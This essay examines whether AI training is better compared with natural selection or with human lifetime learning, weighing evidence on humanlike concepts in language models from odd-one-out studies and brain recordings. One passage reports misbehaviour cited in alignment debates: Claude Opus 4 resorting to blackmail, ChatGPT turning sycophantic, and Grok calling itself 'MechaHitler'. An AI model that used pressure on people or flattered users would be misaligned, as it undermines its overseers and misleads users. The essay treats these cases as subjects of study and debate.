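# Humanlike concepts and shared representations in language models as a test of the evolution and human-learning analogies

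## The two analogies and what is being tested

Large language models are computer programs that produce text one piece at a time by predicting what comes next. Developers set up a large network of simple arithmetic units, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts it on an enormous body of human writing. Because engineers do not design the result directly, they have no blueprint that shows how it will behave. People who want to forecast its behaviour have often reasoned from the two other processes known to produce minds. On the *evolution analogy*, AI training resembles natural selection acting on genomes, so evolution's results are a guide to training's results. On the *human-learning analogy*, training resembles what a brain learns within one lifetime, so human development is the better guide.

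The choice matters because people use these analogies to predict what AI systems will want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that advanced AI would end humanity, points out that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people want many other things. He expects training to miss its target in a similar way. *Genes did misalignment first* argues more generally that gradient descent, the usual training method, and natural selection are both optimisation procedures, so the products of natural selection may hold lessons for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Others think people rely on the comparison far too much. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offer parables and analogies in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* where a reader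 would expect evidence.

Language models appear to form concepts like ours, and models of different designs appear to form concepts similar to one another's. Some people count this as evidence for the human-learning analogy. Whether it is depends on exactly which things each analogy compares.

### How a language model learns

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its *weights*. A large model has many billions of them, and they stay the same from one input to the next. To turn text into an output, the network also computes intermediate numbers called *activations*, which exist only while it processes that particular input.

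In the main phase of training, *pretraining*, the network sees a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or fragment of a word). Its error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the text runs "the cat sat on the" and the next word is "mat". A network that gave "mat" a probability of 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3, and one that gave it 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7. *Gradient descent* is the method that repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that reduces this error. For each weight w it works out how fast the loss L would change if w rose slightly, then takes a small step the other way:

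new w = old w − (step size) × ∂L/∂w

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them repeatedly over trillions of tokens. Developers usually then add reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores can come, for example, from human raters or from a program that checks whether code runs.

After that the weights normally stay frozen, yet the model can still learn from its *prompt*, the text a user gives it. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives an example in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). A model given a list of house sizes and prices will continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line to data it has never seen.

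A language model stores far less about each token of its training text than about each token of its prompt. In the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 keeps about 0.07 bits in its weights per token of training text and about 320 kilobytes in stored activations per token of prompt, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy, an early researcher at OpenAI, compares what is in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the prompt to working memory.

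### Pope's three levels

Natural selection requires that individuals differ in heritable ways and in how many offspring they leave. Genes that help their carriers reproduce become more common. Within-lifetime learning happens within one individual, as experience strengthens some connections between brain cells and weakens others.

The alignment researcher Quintin Pope spells out how the two processes nest in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). A generation of animals is born, learns for a lifetime, and dies, and its learning dies with it. Only then does evolution take one small step, by slightly changing the balance of genes in the species. Assuming two updates a second and a twenty-year generation, Pope reckons that a single brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates for each step evolution takes. (Humans have a partial way around the loss, since culture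 passes some learning on.)

In an earlier post, *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Pope sorts the parts of any learning system into three levels:

| Level | What it does | In humans | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Configures the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Middle | Stores learned information and behaviour | Connectome (the brain's pattern of connections) | Weights |
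| Bottom | Applies what is stored to the present situation | Brain activity | Activations |

Training code fixes how the layers of a network connect, how to compute the loss and how the weights should change in response. The genome similarly lays out the brain's regions and cell types and sets the rules by which its connections change. Neither contains much of what the finished system knows. A person and a language model both have to learn French, for example. Pope allows exceptions for the brain, such as the circuits that regulate heartbeat, and says that genes also influence what a person comes to value by building the brain's reward circuits.

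With the parts matched this way, training resembles lifetime learning, because gradient descent and a person's experience both act on the middle row. Natural selection acts on the top row. Its nearest counterpart in AI would be a search over many versions of the training code that trains a network from scratch for each version and then discards it. Developers do some of this, but Pope notes that they get better results by using most of their computing power on one large training run. Pope adds that both brains and current models learn mostly from prediction and relatively little from reward.

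The table also changes what counts as a fair comparison. A prehistoric hunter and a modern office worker have nearly the same genome but very different experience, so on Pope's scheme they are two training runs of almost the same code on different data. The evolution analogy often treats them instead as one trained system moved to new surroundings.

Pope is comparing mechanisms and does not claim that the comparison makes models people. In a footnote to the post on the sharp left turn, Pope says that human learning may not be very informative about AI either, only more informative than evolution, which is a very low bar.

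### The rival mapping

A commenter on Pope's post instead likened a language model's training to an evolutionary history of many lifetimes, which matter now only through how they shaped the way the model interprets input. The current lifetime is what happens as the deployed model reads a particular prompt. Yudkowsky seems to have something close to this in mind. When he said on a podcast that AI systems do not get smarter as you run them, Pope took him to be talking about training, but Yudkowsky replied that he had meant GPT-4 in use, after training had finished.

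The AI researcher Jacob Buckman defends the same mapping in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, starting from differences between training and human learning. Pretraining takes orders of magnitude more text than any person sees. Teaching a network a new skill by gradient descent takes a large dataset, whereas a person may need only an explanation or a handful of examples. Networks can also abruptly lose an old skill while acquiring a new one. If pretraining corresponds to evolution, these differences are no longer puzzling, because evolution was also slow and needed a vast amount of experience. In-context learning, which is quick and works from few examples, then corresponds to human learning. Buckman adds that, under certain assumptions, the expected change in a trait under natural selection follows the gradient of fitness. Critics of the comparison answer that gradient descent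 computes a direction and moves one network along it, with no population of competing candidates and no culling.

Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, based an experiment on the rival mapping. (The transformer is the network design behind most language models.) In their version, changing the weights corresponds to genetic evolution, and using the prompt corresponds to plasticity, the ability of one genotype to produce different traits in response to cues. For example, of two genetically identical water fleas, only the one that smells a predator grows a protective helmet. Biologists expect evolution to favor plasticity where the environment is changeable and the cues are reliable, and fixed traits where the environment is stable.

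The researchers trained small four-layer transformers on two tasks, predicting points on a wave and assigning binary labels to handwritten characters. They varied how often the right answers changed during training and how reliable the examples in the prompt were. Then they tested each model on prompts whose examples contradicted the current training environment, to see which source it relied on. Models relied more on their weights when the environment was stable, and more on the prompt when the environment was volatile and prompts were reliable, as the biology predicts. The one clear exception was in the character task, where models trained with perfectly reliable prompts kept using them even in a perfectly stable environment. Biologists would expect the drawbacks of plasticity to count against this.

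This is good evidence that evolutionary theory can predict how a network divides its work between slow and fast storage, but much weaker evidence that pretraining corresponds to evolution. Any learner with both a slow and a fast store would face the same trade-off. A person faces it within one lifetime, for example, when they memorise a friend's permanent address but look up train times, which change.

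The disagreement is over whether a model's weights are more like a genome or a brain. Their size and content favour the brain comparison. Patel, talking to Karpathy, points out that a genome of about three gigabytes cannot specify every connection in a brain. Evolution therefore looks more like a search for a learning algorithm, he argues, whereas pretraining clearly stores knowledge. Buckman concedes that large models already have more parameters than human DNA has room for, and that a model at the start of a session is far more capable than a newborn. Karpathy, who calls pretraining "crappy evolution", accepts much of Patel's point but replies that pretraining both takes in facts and builds the internal circuits that make in-context learning possible. Building those circuits does seem similar to what evolution does.

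Frozen weights are another difficulty. A brain rewires itself as it learns, while a model reading a prompt has to do everything with activations. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* raises this objection about learning that continues over millions of steps, and a reply there points out that a model can write notes to itself and read them back.

Researchers also disagree about how much of a mind the genome specifies, and the rival mapping looks better the more it specifies. Steven Byrnes, answering CuriousApe11's question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), holds that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm. He contrasts this with a school around the psychologist Steven Pinker that gives lifetime learning a smaller role, and places Yudkowsky and Soares closer to that school.

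Some people don't choose between the two analogies. Amodei places pretraining between evolution and human learning, because models start from random weights and need trillions of tokens, while a baby's brain already has a good deal of structure at birth. *Nested Learning* (2025) removes the boundary altogether by treating pretraining as in-context learning whose context is the entire training set. In this view, training and use differ in how often each part of the system updates, and in whether what one part learns passes to another.

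A third comparison is with selective breeding. Dog breeders choose which animals reproduce and in what surroundings, much as developers choose the training text and what to reward. Nobody makes such choices in natural selection, and a parent cannot redesign a child's reward circuits. But breeding is less precise than training, because breeders have to wait for a useful variation to appear, while gradient descent adjusts every weight directly.

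### Terms for the evidence

Arguments about mechanism have not settled the matter, so it helps to look inside models at the concepts they form. A *representation* is the pattern of internal activity a network uses to encode an input. For example, the word "dog" becomes a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and in a typical model this list is closer to the list for "wolf" than to the list for "invoice". A *feature* is a direction or pattern inside the network that responds to one recognisable property of the input, such as a pattern that grows strong whenever the text is about bridges.

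Features usually overlap, so researchers need tools to separate them. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For a sentence about rain in Paris, features for weather and France might be active while thousands of others are not. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property from the representations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

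*Representational convergence* means that separately trained models come to encode the same inputs in similar ways. For example, two models from different companies have converged if both place "dog" near "wolf" and far from "invoice", and agree in this way across thousands of words. Pope cites an experiment in which researchers joined parts of networks from different training runs and the combined network still worked.

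The last term concerns how far a finding should move anyone's opinion. A *Bayes factor* is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another:

Bayes factor = P(observation | hypothesis A) ÷ P(observation | hypothesis B)

Multiplying your earlier odds of A over B by this number gives the odds you should hold afterwards. In an invented example, humanlike concepts have a probability of 0.8 if the human-learning analogy is right and 0.4 if the evolution analogy is. The factor is 2, so someone who began at even odds should move to two to one, or about 67%, in favor of the human-learning analogy. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.85, the factor would be barely above 1, and even a striking finding would do little to distinguish the analogies.

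### Two questions

The first question is whether the evidence about concepts favours one analogy over the other. Even if trained models resemble us, they may not have learned as we do, because different processes can produce similar results, just as a photograph can resemble a face without forming the way a face does.

The second question is whether shared text explains the evidence instead. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of human concepts. A system nothing like a child might still learn from that writing to sort animals and furniture as we do, and two such systems might agree with each other because they were trained on much the same text. If so, humanlike concepts would be about equally likely under either analogy, and the Bayes factor would be close to 1.

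## Stating what each analogy predicts

A Bayes factor is only as reliable as the two probabilities it compares, and people who already know the result can easily choose probabilities that suit them. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of AI misbehaviour as evidence that models have alien drives. The list includes Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, ChatGPT becoming extremely sycophantic after an update, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues call every item on the same list distinctly human, noting in Grok's case that Hitler was a real person. Without an agreed standard for what would count as alien, each side could claim the whole list as evidence for its view.

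We can do better with concepts, because several people wrote down what they expected before researchers had good tools for looking inside large language models. But their reasons often had little to do with either analogy.

### Item 33

*AGI Ruin* (2022) is Yudkowsky's numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In the version on the website of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, he writes in item 33 that an AI "doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". He applies this to GPT-3, a language model which already existed. He thinks that even if people could see past its enormous tables of numbers, what lay behind them would very likely not translate well into human thinking. Item 33 is therefore a prediction about language models as well as future superintelligence.

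Yudkowsky does not derive item 33 from evolution. It is the last in a group of points about why interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, won't solve the problem. In item 32, he argues that words are only a trace of our real thoughts, so a system that imitates our words need not share the thinking underneath. He brings up evolution in items 15, 16 and 21, which are about goals.

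Item 21 even gives some reason to expect the opposite about concepts. Yudkowsky writes there that questions about what the environment is like have something like a single answer. A system with false beliefs makes bad predictions, and training corrects them. Nothing comparable corrects its goals, and he expects this of natural selection and gradient descent alike. Someone who read only the evolutionary items would therefore expect an AI to have strange goals and an accurate picture of the world. (An accurate picture need not use our concepts, since two good maps can divide the same country into different regions.)

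Eight researchers at Google DeepMind gave their views on the list in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), and item 33 was among the points they disagreed about most. One agreed with it for highly intelligent AI. Another thought researchers knew too little about how networks work to judge. One disagreed because the natural abstraction hypothesis (discussed below) seemed likely to be true. None of their comments on the item mentioned evolution.

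Yudkowsky later took a milder position. In an online exchange in 2024, he expected an AI's concepts to match ours noticeably when they only serve to predict nature, as "electron" does. He expected a weaker match for concepts about possible actions, and the weakest for concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings. For instance, an AI that never experiences effort might have no concept of "easy to understand". This version is easier to test because it predicts where the differences should be.

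### The space of possible minds

Item 33 fits Yudkowsky's older picture of human minds as a tiny part of a vast space of possible minds. The idea of such a space goes back at least to a 1984 paper by Aaron Sloman. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) starts from Sloman's paper, treats minds as software, and proves that there are infinitely many of them.

In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), Yudkowsky mapped the space of possible minds. All humans fit into one small dot, surrounded by a region of enhanced minds that we would still recognise as people, then a wider region of whatever those might grow into, and then everything else. He wrote that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a human resembles a petunia.

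He supports the picture by counting the minds that could be specified in a trillion bits or less. There are roughly two to the trillionth power of them, so a claim that *all* minds do something has that many chances to be false, while a claim that *at least one* does it has that many chances to be true. He advises against generalising about minds as such.

This is a good reason to reject the claim that every possible mind must think as we do, but we can't infer from it how likely the minds people build are to think differently. Similarly, nobody expects the next book in a shop to be gibberish, even though nearly all possible 300-page strings of letters are.

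Evolution's role here is to explain why humans are alike. *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) argues that complex biological machinery needs many genes working together. If gene B is useful only alongside gene A, then A has to become nearly universal before selection can strongly favour B. Machinery that accumulates this way ends up in almost everyone. AI systems have no such ancestry, so this reason to expect similarity doesn't apply to them, but its absence isn't a reason to expect difference.

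A reader of the 2008 essay also objected to the petunia comparison, which rests on a molecular machine that plants and animals share. He replied that every English document contains the word "the", but that this doesn't make *Hamlet* closer to a restaurant menu than to a foreign play.

### Who reasons from evolution

Some people, mostly in online discussions, appeal to evolution to argue that an AI's concepts could be alien to us, but their argument assumes that AI training is unlike evolution, which contradicts the evolution analogy. They argue that evolution gave humans their concepts and a very different process produces AI, so there is no reason to expect an AI to share them. One commenter adds that extraterrestrials would probably be closer to us than an AI would, because they would have evolved.

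In *The space of minds* (2025), Karpathy also reasons from a contrast between animals and language models. Survival in a dangerous world gave animals fear, anger, disgust and a drive for status. Language models are optimized to imitate human text, collect rewards on set tasks, and please the average user. Karpathy concludes that they are our first contact with a non-animal intelligence, though he says their roots in human writing muddle the picture. He mostly lists drives and abilities, and makes no specific prediction about how a model will sort animals or furniture.

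Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution as an analogy to predict preferences. It would have been hard to foresee that evolution would produce a taste for ice cream, and they think it will be just as hard to foresee what a trained AI will want. Their book's website has the same emphasis. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* treats curiosity as an instinct that evolution honed, and *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* says that a machine could be highly intelligent without the brain circuitry behind human vengefulness or fairness.

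*If AIs are trained on human data*, a page on the same site, accepts that human data makes humanlike concepts more salient to an AI but argues that this doesn't help much. In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, treats the point as a difference between AI training and natural selection. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that could have become a motive, whereas a model trained on human writing plausibly has concepts such as goodness.

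If language models turn out to have humanlike concepts, that counts against item 33 as Yudkowsky wrote it, but not directly against the evolution analogy, because the analogy's main users never based a prediction about concepts on it.

### Pope's argument for humanlike minds

The case on the other side is more explicit. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope answers the picture of humans as one corner of a giant sphere. Real data with many dimensions almost never fill a sphere, he says. They lie along thin, tangled strands with vast gaps between them, and he expects the minds that people could build soon to do the same. His argument runs roughly as follows:

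1. Few learning processes can build a powerful mind under real conditions. Researchers have tried many alternatives, such as evolving network designs in simulation and letting networks edit their own weights, and mostly these don't work very well.
2. Brains and leading AI systems both use one of the few that do, mostly prediction plus a little learning from reward. Most of the researchers involved weren't trying to copy the brain, only to find something that did well at language.
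3. Once the learning process and the data are fixed, not much freedom is left. In one experiment, researchers successfully trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters by varying only 40.
4. The data for powerful AI systems come mostly from human text, and much of that from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This makes the systems still more like us.

Human text is a separate cause from the learning process, and either could operate without the other. A brainlike learner could receive only radio signals from distant stars, and human text could be given to a program that only counts which words appear near each other. Only the learning process supports the human-learning analogy. Pope presents the text as an addition to that analogy, but he also thinks future minds will differ more because of their data than because of the details of how they learn.

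A similar process does not guarantee similar concepts. Critics of this argument imagine a predictor with unlimited computing power. It could have the same objective and data as a language model and still represent the world nothing like a person does, for example by simulating entire universes in full detail. The critics conclude that someone has to look inside the actual systems and compare their concepts.

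The step about text also has a gap. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* points out that language models learn to predict *logs* of human thoughts, not the thoughts themselves. What people type also depends on the world outside their minds. A page of football results, for instance, reflects the matches at least as much as the mind of whoever typed it. Text can therefore pass on our concepts only to the extent that they leave traces in writing.

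### Evolution also converges

Pope's second step depends on evolution and human engineers having arrived at similar solutions. If evolution can find solutions similar to those of human engineers, it isn't obvious why a process that resembles evolution should produce alien concepts.

Biologists know many cases of *convergent evolution*, in which separate lineages evolve the same solution. Humans and octopuses both have camera-like eyes, with a lens that focuses an image on a retina. Their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had only simple light-sensitive organs, so each lineage evolved its lens separately. They arrived at the same design because there are a limited number of ways to form a sharp image. The details still differ because the two lineages have different histories. In the human eye, nerve fibres run in front of the light-detecting cells and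 leave through a gap that causes a blind spot, while in the octopus eye they run behind those cells and cause no blind spot.

Some examples may be closer to concepts. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* describes Irene Pepperberg's thirty years of work with Alex, an African grey parrot. Alex could identify colours, shapes and quantities, and understood "same", "different", "bigger" and "smaller". The ancestors of birds and mammals diverged more than 300 million years ago. But Alex spent those thirty years learning from people, in English, so we can't tell from his case how much of this ability came from evolution and how much from learning.

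The evolution analogy therefore predicts similar results where a problem has few good solutions, and results that depend on accidents of history elsewhere. Using it to forecast a model's concepts requires deciding which case each concept is more like. "Dog" may be more like the lens, because dogs form a cluster of similar animals, while "weed" may be more like the blind spot, because what counts as a weed depends on what a gardener wants.

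### Human learning does not start from nothing

The human-learning analogy doesn't directly predict humanlike concepts either. Babies begin with biases that language models lack. Newborns tend to look towards patterns that resemble faces, and young children usually take a new word to name a whole object rather than one of its parts. Models also have no body. Pope accepts that evolution biased human learning towards abilities that mattered for survival.

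On a strict reading of the human-learning analogy, a model learns in a similar way to a human, but from a different starting point and very different experience, which could easily produce different concepts. Predicting that the concepts match requires the further assumption that the starting point matters little compared with what comes after. Pope gives some reasons to believe this. When a person loses a sense, the brain puts the regions that served it to other uses. And although engineers developed the transformer for language, almost the same design can learn to recognise images, process audio and play games. This is decent evidence that both kinds of learner are flexible, but much weaker evidence about whether they would form the same concepts.

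If inborn drives do matter, the mismatches should be concentrated in concepts such as "disgusting" or "tiring", which depend on having a body like ours. But Yudkowsky's milder view also predicts the largest differences in concepts that depend on how the thinker itself works, so we could not tell from differences there which analogy was right.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

A third possibility is that the world itself leads learners to the same concepts. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. For example, a complete description of the gas in a sealed cylinder with a piston would give the position and speed of every molecule, perhaps 10²³ of them. But almost nothing outside the cylinder depends on those details. To work out how much weight the piston can hold up, you need only the temperature, the volume and the amount of gas.

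In symbols, let X be the full state of the gas and Y be things far away from it. A summary S(X) keeps everything relevant if

P(Y | X) = P(Y | S(X))

The natural abstraction is the smallest summary that lets someone predict distant things about as well as they could by knowing every molecule.

Wentworth's hypothesis combines three claims. Most things in the world have summaries far smaller than their full states. These summaries are largely the concepts people already use, such as "temperature", "tree" or "car". A wide range of learners will find them, because no learner can track every molecule. Some of these claims could be true and others false. For example, the world might have good summaries that people have missed.

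The *shared-world explanation* for a match between models and people is that evolution, a child and gradient descent all deal with the same world, so all should arrive at much the same concepts. This explanation favors neither analogy. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is a related idea about agreement between models.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives several reasons to doubt that AI will share our concepts, none of them drawn from evolution. There may be many workable ways to divide up reality, and which one we use may depend on our needs. For example, nobody would have invented the concept of a pawn without first wanting to play a game. There may also be better concepts than ours, or the world may be very unlike our picture of it. Physicists have replaced most of the ancient Greeks' basic concepts, while the concept of a dog has hardly changed. The essay therefore predicts that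 advanced AI will keep something like our concepts of everyday objects and develop unfamiliar ones in science and mathematics. If that is right, the pressure to fit the world makes weaker models' concepts more like ours but could later make stronger models' concepts less like ours.

### What each explanation predicts

The essay mentions that learning a human language might simply *mean* learning the concepts in it, which would be another route to shared concepts. This is a strong form of the *shared-text explanation*, that models match people and each other because they learn from the same human writing. The *shared-process explanation* is that models match people because both learn in a similar way. The *shared-architecture explanation*, which covers only agreement between models, is that their designs impose similar structure before any learning happens.

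Several of these explanations could each account for part of a match. The table lists what to expect if each were the main cause.

| Explanation | Models trained on human text match people | Different designs trained on the same text agree | The same design trained on different text agrees | Learners without human text match people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared process | Yes | Yes, if both designs learn by a similar process | Partly, depending on how different the text is | Yes, if they learn as we do and from similar enough experience |
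| Shared text | Yes | Yes | No, or only as far as the texts overlap | No |
| Shared world | Yes | Yes | Yes, if both texts describe the same world | Yes, if their data reflect the world we live in |
| Shared architecture | No prediction | No, unless the designs have a lot in common | Yes | No prediction |

The most frequently cited observation, that models trained on human text match people, is the least useful for choosing between explanations, because shared text and shared process both make it likely. Learners not trained on human text are much more informative. To use invented numbers, if such a learner had a 0.7 probability of matching people under shared process and 0.1 under shared text, a match would favour shared process by seven to one.

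Two collections of English web pages may have no sentence in common and still come from people with the same concepts. So when models of the same design are trained on different texts, agreement between the models counts against the shared-text explanation only if the texts differ in what a model could learn from them about those concepts.

None of the four observations clearly shows whether a model shares our concepts because it learns as we do or because it learns about the same world. A network trained on camera images that groups animals as we do might have learned as a child does, or it might have found groups that any competent learner would find. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need learners that work very differently from brains but observe the same world. If those learners also ended up with our concepts, researchers could infer little from the match about how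 any of them learned.

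## Checking whether a model's concepts are humanlike

A *humanlike concept* is a model's grouping of things that matches how people group them, according to a stated measure. The same model can look very humanlike by one measure and much less so by another. Researchers have compared models with people's judgments and brain recordings, and have looked inside models for concepts that people recognise.

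### Odd-one-out judgments

In an odd-one-out trial, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two, without being told what kind of similarity to use. Given a tomato, milk and a table, most people would pick the table, since the other two are food. If wine replaces the table, they may pick the tomato, because milk and wine are both drinks. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) uses much the same example to explain the design. The third object sets the context for comparing the other two, so trials with many third objects show the different ways two things can be alike.

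The standard set has 1,854 objects, from aardvark to zucchini, which can form about 1.06 billion different triplets. Researchers can't collect that many answers, but they don't need to. They give each object a short list of weights, one for each of several dimensions, and look for the weights that best predict people's choices. If x_i is the list for object i, the similarity of two objects is the dot product x_i·x_j, which is large when both objects have high weights on the same dimensions. The predicted probability that k is the odd one out is then

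P(k is odd) = e^(x_i·x_j) ÷ (e^(x_i·x_j) + e^(x_i·x_k) + e^(x_j·x_k))

Suppose there are only two dimensions, food and drink. A tomato has weights (2, 0), milk and wine both have (1, 2), and a table has (0, 0). Tomato and milk have a similarity of 2, and the table has a similarity of 0 to each of them, so the formula gives the table a 79% chance of being the odd one out. If wine replaces the table, milk and wine have a similarity of 5, and the tomato has a 91% chance of being the odd one out. A fitting program starts from random weights and adjusts them to make the predictions as good as it can. A map of 1,854 objects on 66 dimensions has only about 122,000 weights, so a few million trials are enough to fit it.

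Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, used 4.7 million trials that 12,340 people had completed, covering about 0.44% of all possible triplets. They gave the same trials to two models, both now old. GPT-3.5 received a short description of each object, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs. They then fitted a separate map to each model's answers, keeping 66 dimensions because the human map had 66 and further ones added little.

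The maps predicted new choices by the same model or group fairly well. They were right 56.7% of the time for GPT-3.5, 63.4% for Gemini and 64.1% for people, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The best possible scores were about 65%, 74% and 67%, respectively, because models and people don't always repeat their answers. These results show that the models chose in an orderly way, but a model could do that with very strange concepts.

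Du and colleagues compared the models' dimensions with human ones to find out whether the models' concepts were strange. Each model's map had 66 dimensions, and 31 of GPT-3.5's and 42 of Gemini's had a correlation above 0.4 with some human dimension. That is a loose standard, since two measures correlated at 0.4 share only 16% of their variation. Du and colleagues also used the maps to sort objects into 18 everyday categories. Accuracy was 83% with GPT-3.5's map, 78% with Gemini's and 87% with the human map, compared with about 10% by chance.

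People had dimensions for red, white, black and tube-shaped things that GPT-3.5 and Gemini both lacked. GPT-3.5 had separate dimensions for wild animals and livestock, and for frozen treats and hot drinks, where people used broader ones. Gemini combined parts of two human dimensions, "animal-related" and "disgusting", into one for insects.

A model that matches people on one task may not match them on another. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) tested the same concepts in three ways, using odd-one-out choices, lists of an object's features, and ratings of how similar two objects are. People's answers were consistent across the tasks. The similarities in a model's odd-one-out choices accounted for 80% of the variation in people's odd-one-out choices, but those in its pairwise ratings accounted for only 14%. The pairwise ratings accounted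 for 51% of the variation in people's own pairwise ratings. Newer models may be more consistent, but a single odd-one-out study can't establish that a model has one stable set of concepts behind all its answers.

Researchers can also compare models with reference works that many people have compiled. In *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*, Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2023) tried to align the way models arrange 20,000 common words with the arrangement in Wikidata, a public database of facts. For an OpenAI model based on GPT-3, the correct match was among the 50 nearest of 4,000 candidates for more than 60% of the test words, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones. But a collective reference work may not arrange concepts such as "tomato" the way a person does when choosing between a tomato and a glass of milk.

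### Inferring a concept from a description

A word such as "bat" can stand for more than one concept, so it is hard to know which concept a model's representation of the word captures. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by starting from descriptions instead of words. They gave a model a few descriptions paired with the matching words, then a new description without its word. The model should produce "moon" both for "Earth's natural satellite" and for a description of something round that glows in the night sky.

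Their main model was Llama 3 70B, which had pretraining but no reinforcement learning. It gave exactly the intended word 79.5% of the time after one example and 89.5% after 24. To check that it wasn't just looking up memorised pairs, the researchers gave it an example that paired the description they were about to test with a wrong label, such as a random string. When that was the only example, the model copied the wrong label. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly ignored the wrong label and gave the right word. The model was evidently using the examples to work out what kind of answer the task required.

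The researchers then took the model's activations from just before it named the word as its representation of the concept. These predicted people's odd-one-out choices 52.4% of the time, a little over halfway from chance to 67.7%, the maximum possible given how much people disagree. Simple word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers, reached 43.5%. But vectors with a separate list for each meaning of a word reached 49.7%, so much of the model's advantage over simple word vectors may come from removing ambiguity.

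The same representations did better on graded properties, such as how fast or how large various animals are. The correlation between their predictions and people's ratings was above 0.5 for 48 of 52 category-property pairs, with a median of 0.82. One of the exceptions was clothing rated by age.

This is strong evidence that predicting text is enough to produce many humanlike distinctions, since this model had no body, camera or human raters. It is equally strong evidence that human text contains those distinctions.

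### Predicting brain activity

Two systems can give the same answers and reach them in different ways. Brain recordings seem to offer a more direct comparison, and the usual procedure is simple. People read or listen to some text while researchers record their brains. The researchers run the same text through a language model and save its activations. For each small region of the brain, they fit a formula that adds up the activations with different weights:

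predicted brain activity = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

They choose the weights using part of the recording and test the formula on the rest. The *brain score* is a measure of how good the predictions are. One common version is

R² = 1 − (error of the formula ÷ error from always guessing the average)

A score of 0 means the model's activations didn't help predict the recording, and 1 means they predicted it perfectly. Researchers often report the score as a fraction of the highest score possible given the noise in the recording.

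A high score means that a simple weighting of information in the model can predict brain activity. The model and the brain may still do different things with that information. Thermometer readings can predict ice-cream sales, for example, even though a thermometer and a shop work differently.

Some neuroscientists have drawn much stronger conclusions from how well language models predict brain recordings. Schrimpf and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, tested 43 models on three sets of recordings. GPT2-XL, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, did best, and on one set it accounted for all the variation that could be predicted given the noise. They suggested that the brain may also be optimised to predict the next word. Even models with random weights scored well, which led to speculation that the transformer design is brainlike before any training.

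Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, looked directly for next-word predictions in the brain. They asked 50 people to guess each word of a half-hour podcast from the words before it. People were right 28% of the time, and how predictable they found a word correlated at 0.79 with the probability GPT-2 gave it. The researchers then played the podcast to nine epilepsy patients with electrodes in or on their brains, who simply listened. Using word vectors, the researchers could predict the patients' brain activity better than chance up to 800 milliseconds before a word began. They concluded that brains and language models both continually predict the next word, register surprise when it arrives, and represent it in a way that depends on context.

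### Objections to the brain evidence

The early signal could also arise because neighbouring words carry information about each other. If you know that a word is "tree", you can guess that the word before it may have been "pine". A formula given the vector for "tree" might therefore predict the brain's response to "pine", which the listener has already heard, even if the brain predicted nothing.

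To test this, Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, replaced the brain recordings with fixed word vectors and the sound of the speech, neither of which can predict upcoming words. The formula could still detect an upcoming word in both, and detected predictable words more clearly, as it had with the brain recordings. The same happened with Goldstein and colleagues' podcast. Removing the overlap between neighbouring word vectors didn't solve the problem, because the sound still contained that overlap.

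Schönmann and colleagues don't deny that brains predict. Reading times, for example, change with even small differences in how predictable a word is. Their criticism also doesn't undermine the guessing experiment, but that experiment shows only that people, when asked, *can* predict words much as GPT-2 does.

The high brain scores also have problems. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the three sets of recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. In the main one, people read short passages while a scanner took one image after each sentence. Earlier studies had shuffled the sentences before dividing them into fitting and test data, so sentences from the same passage appeared in both. Brain signals change slowly, so images taken close together look alike whatever the person is reading. With shuffled data, a formula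 based only on which images were close together in time predicted the recordings better than GPT2-XL did.

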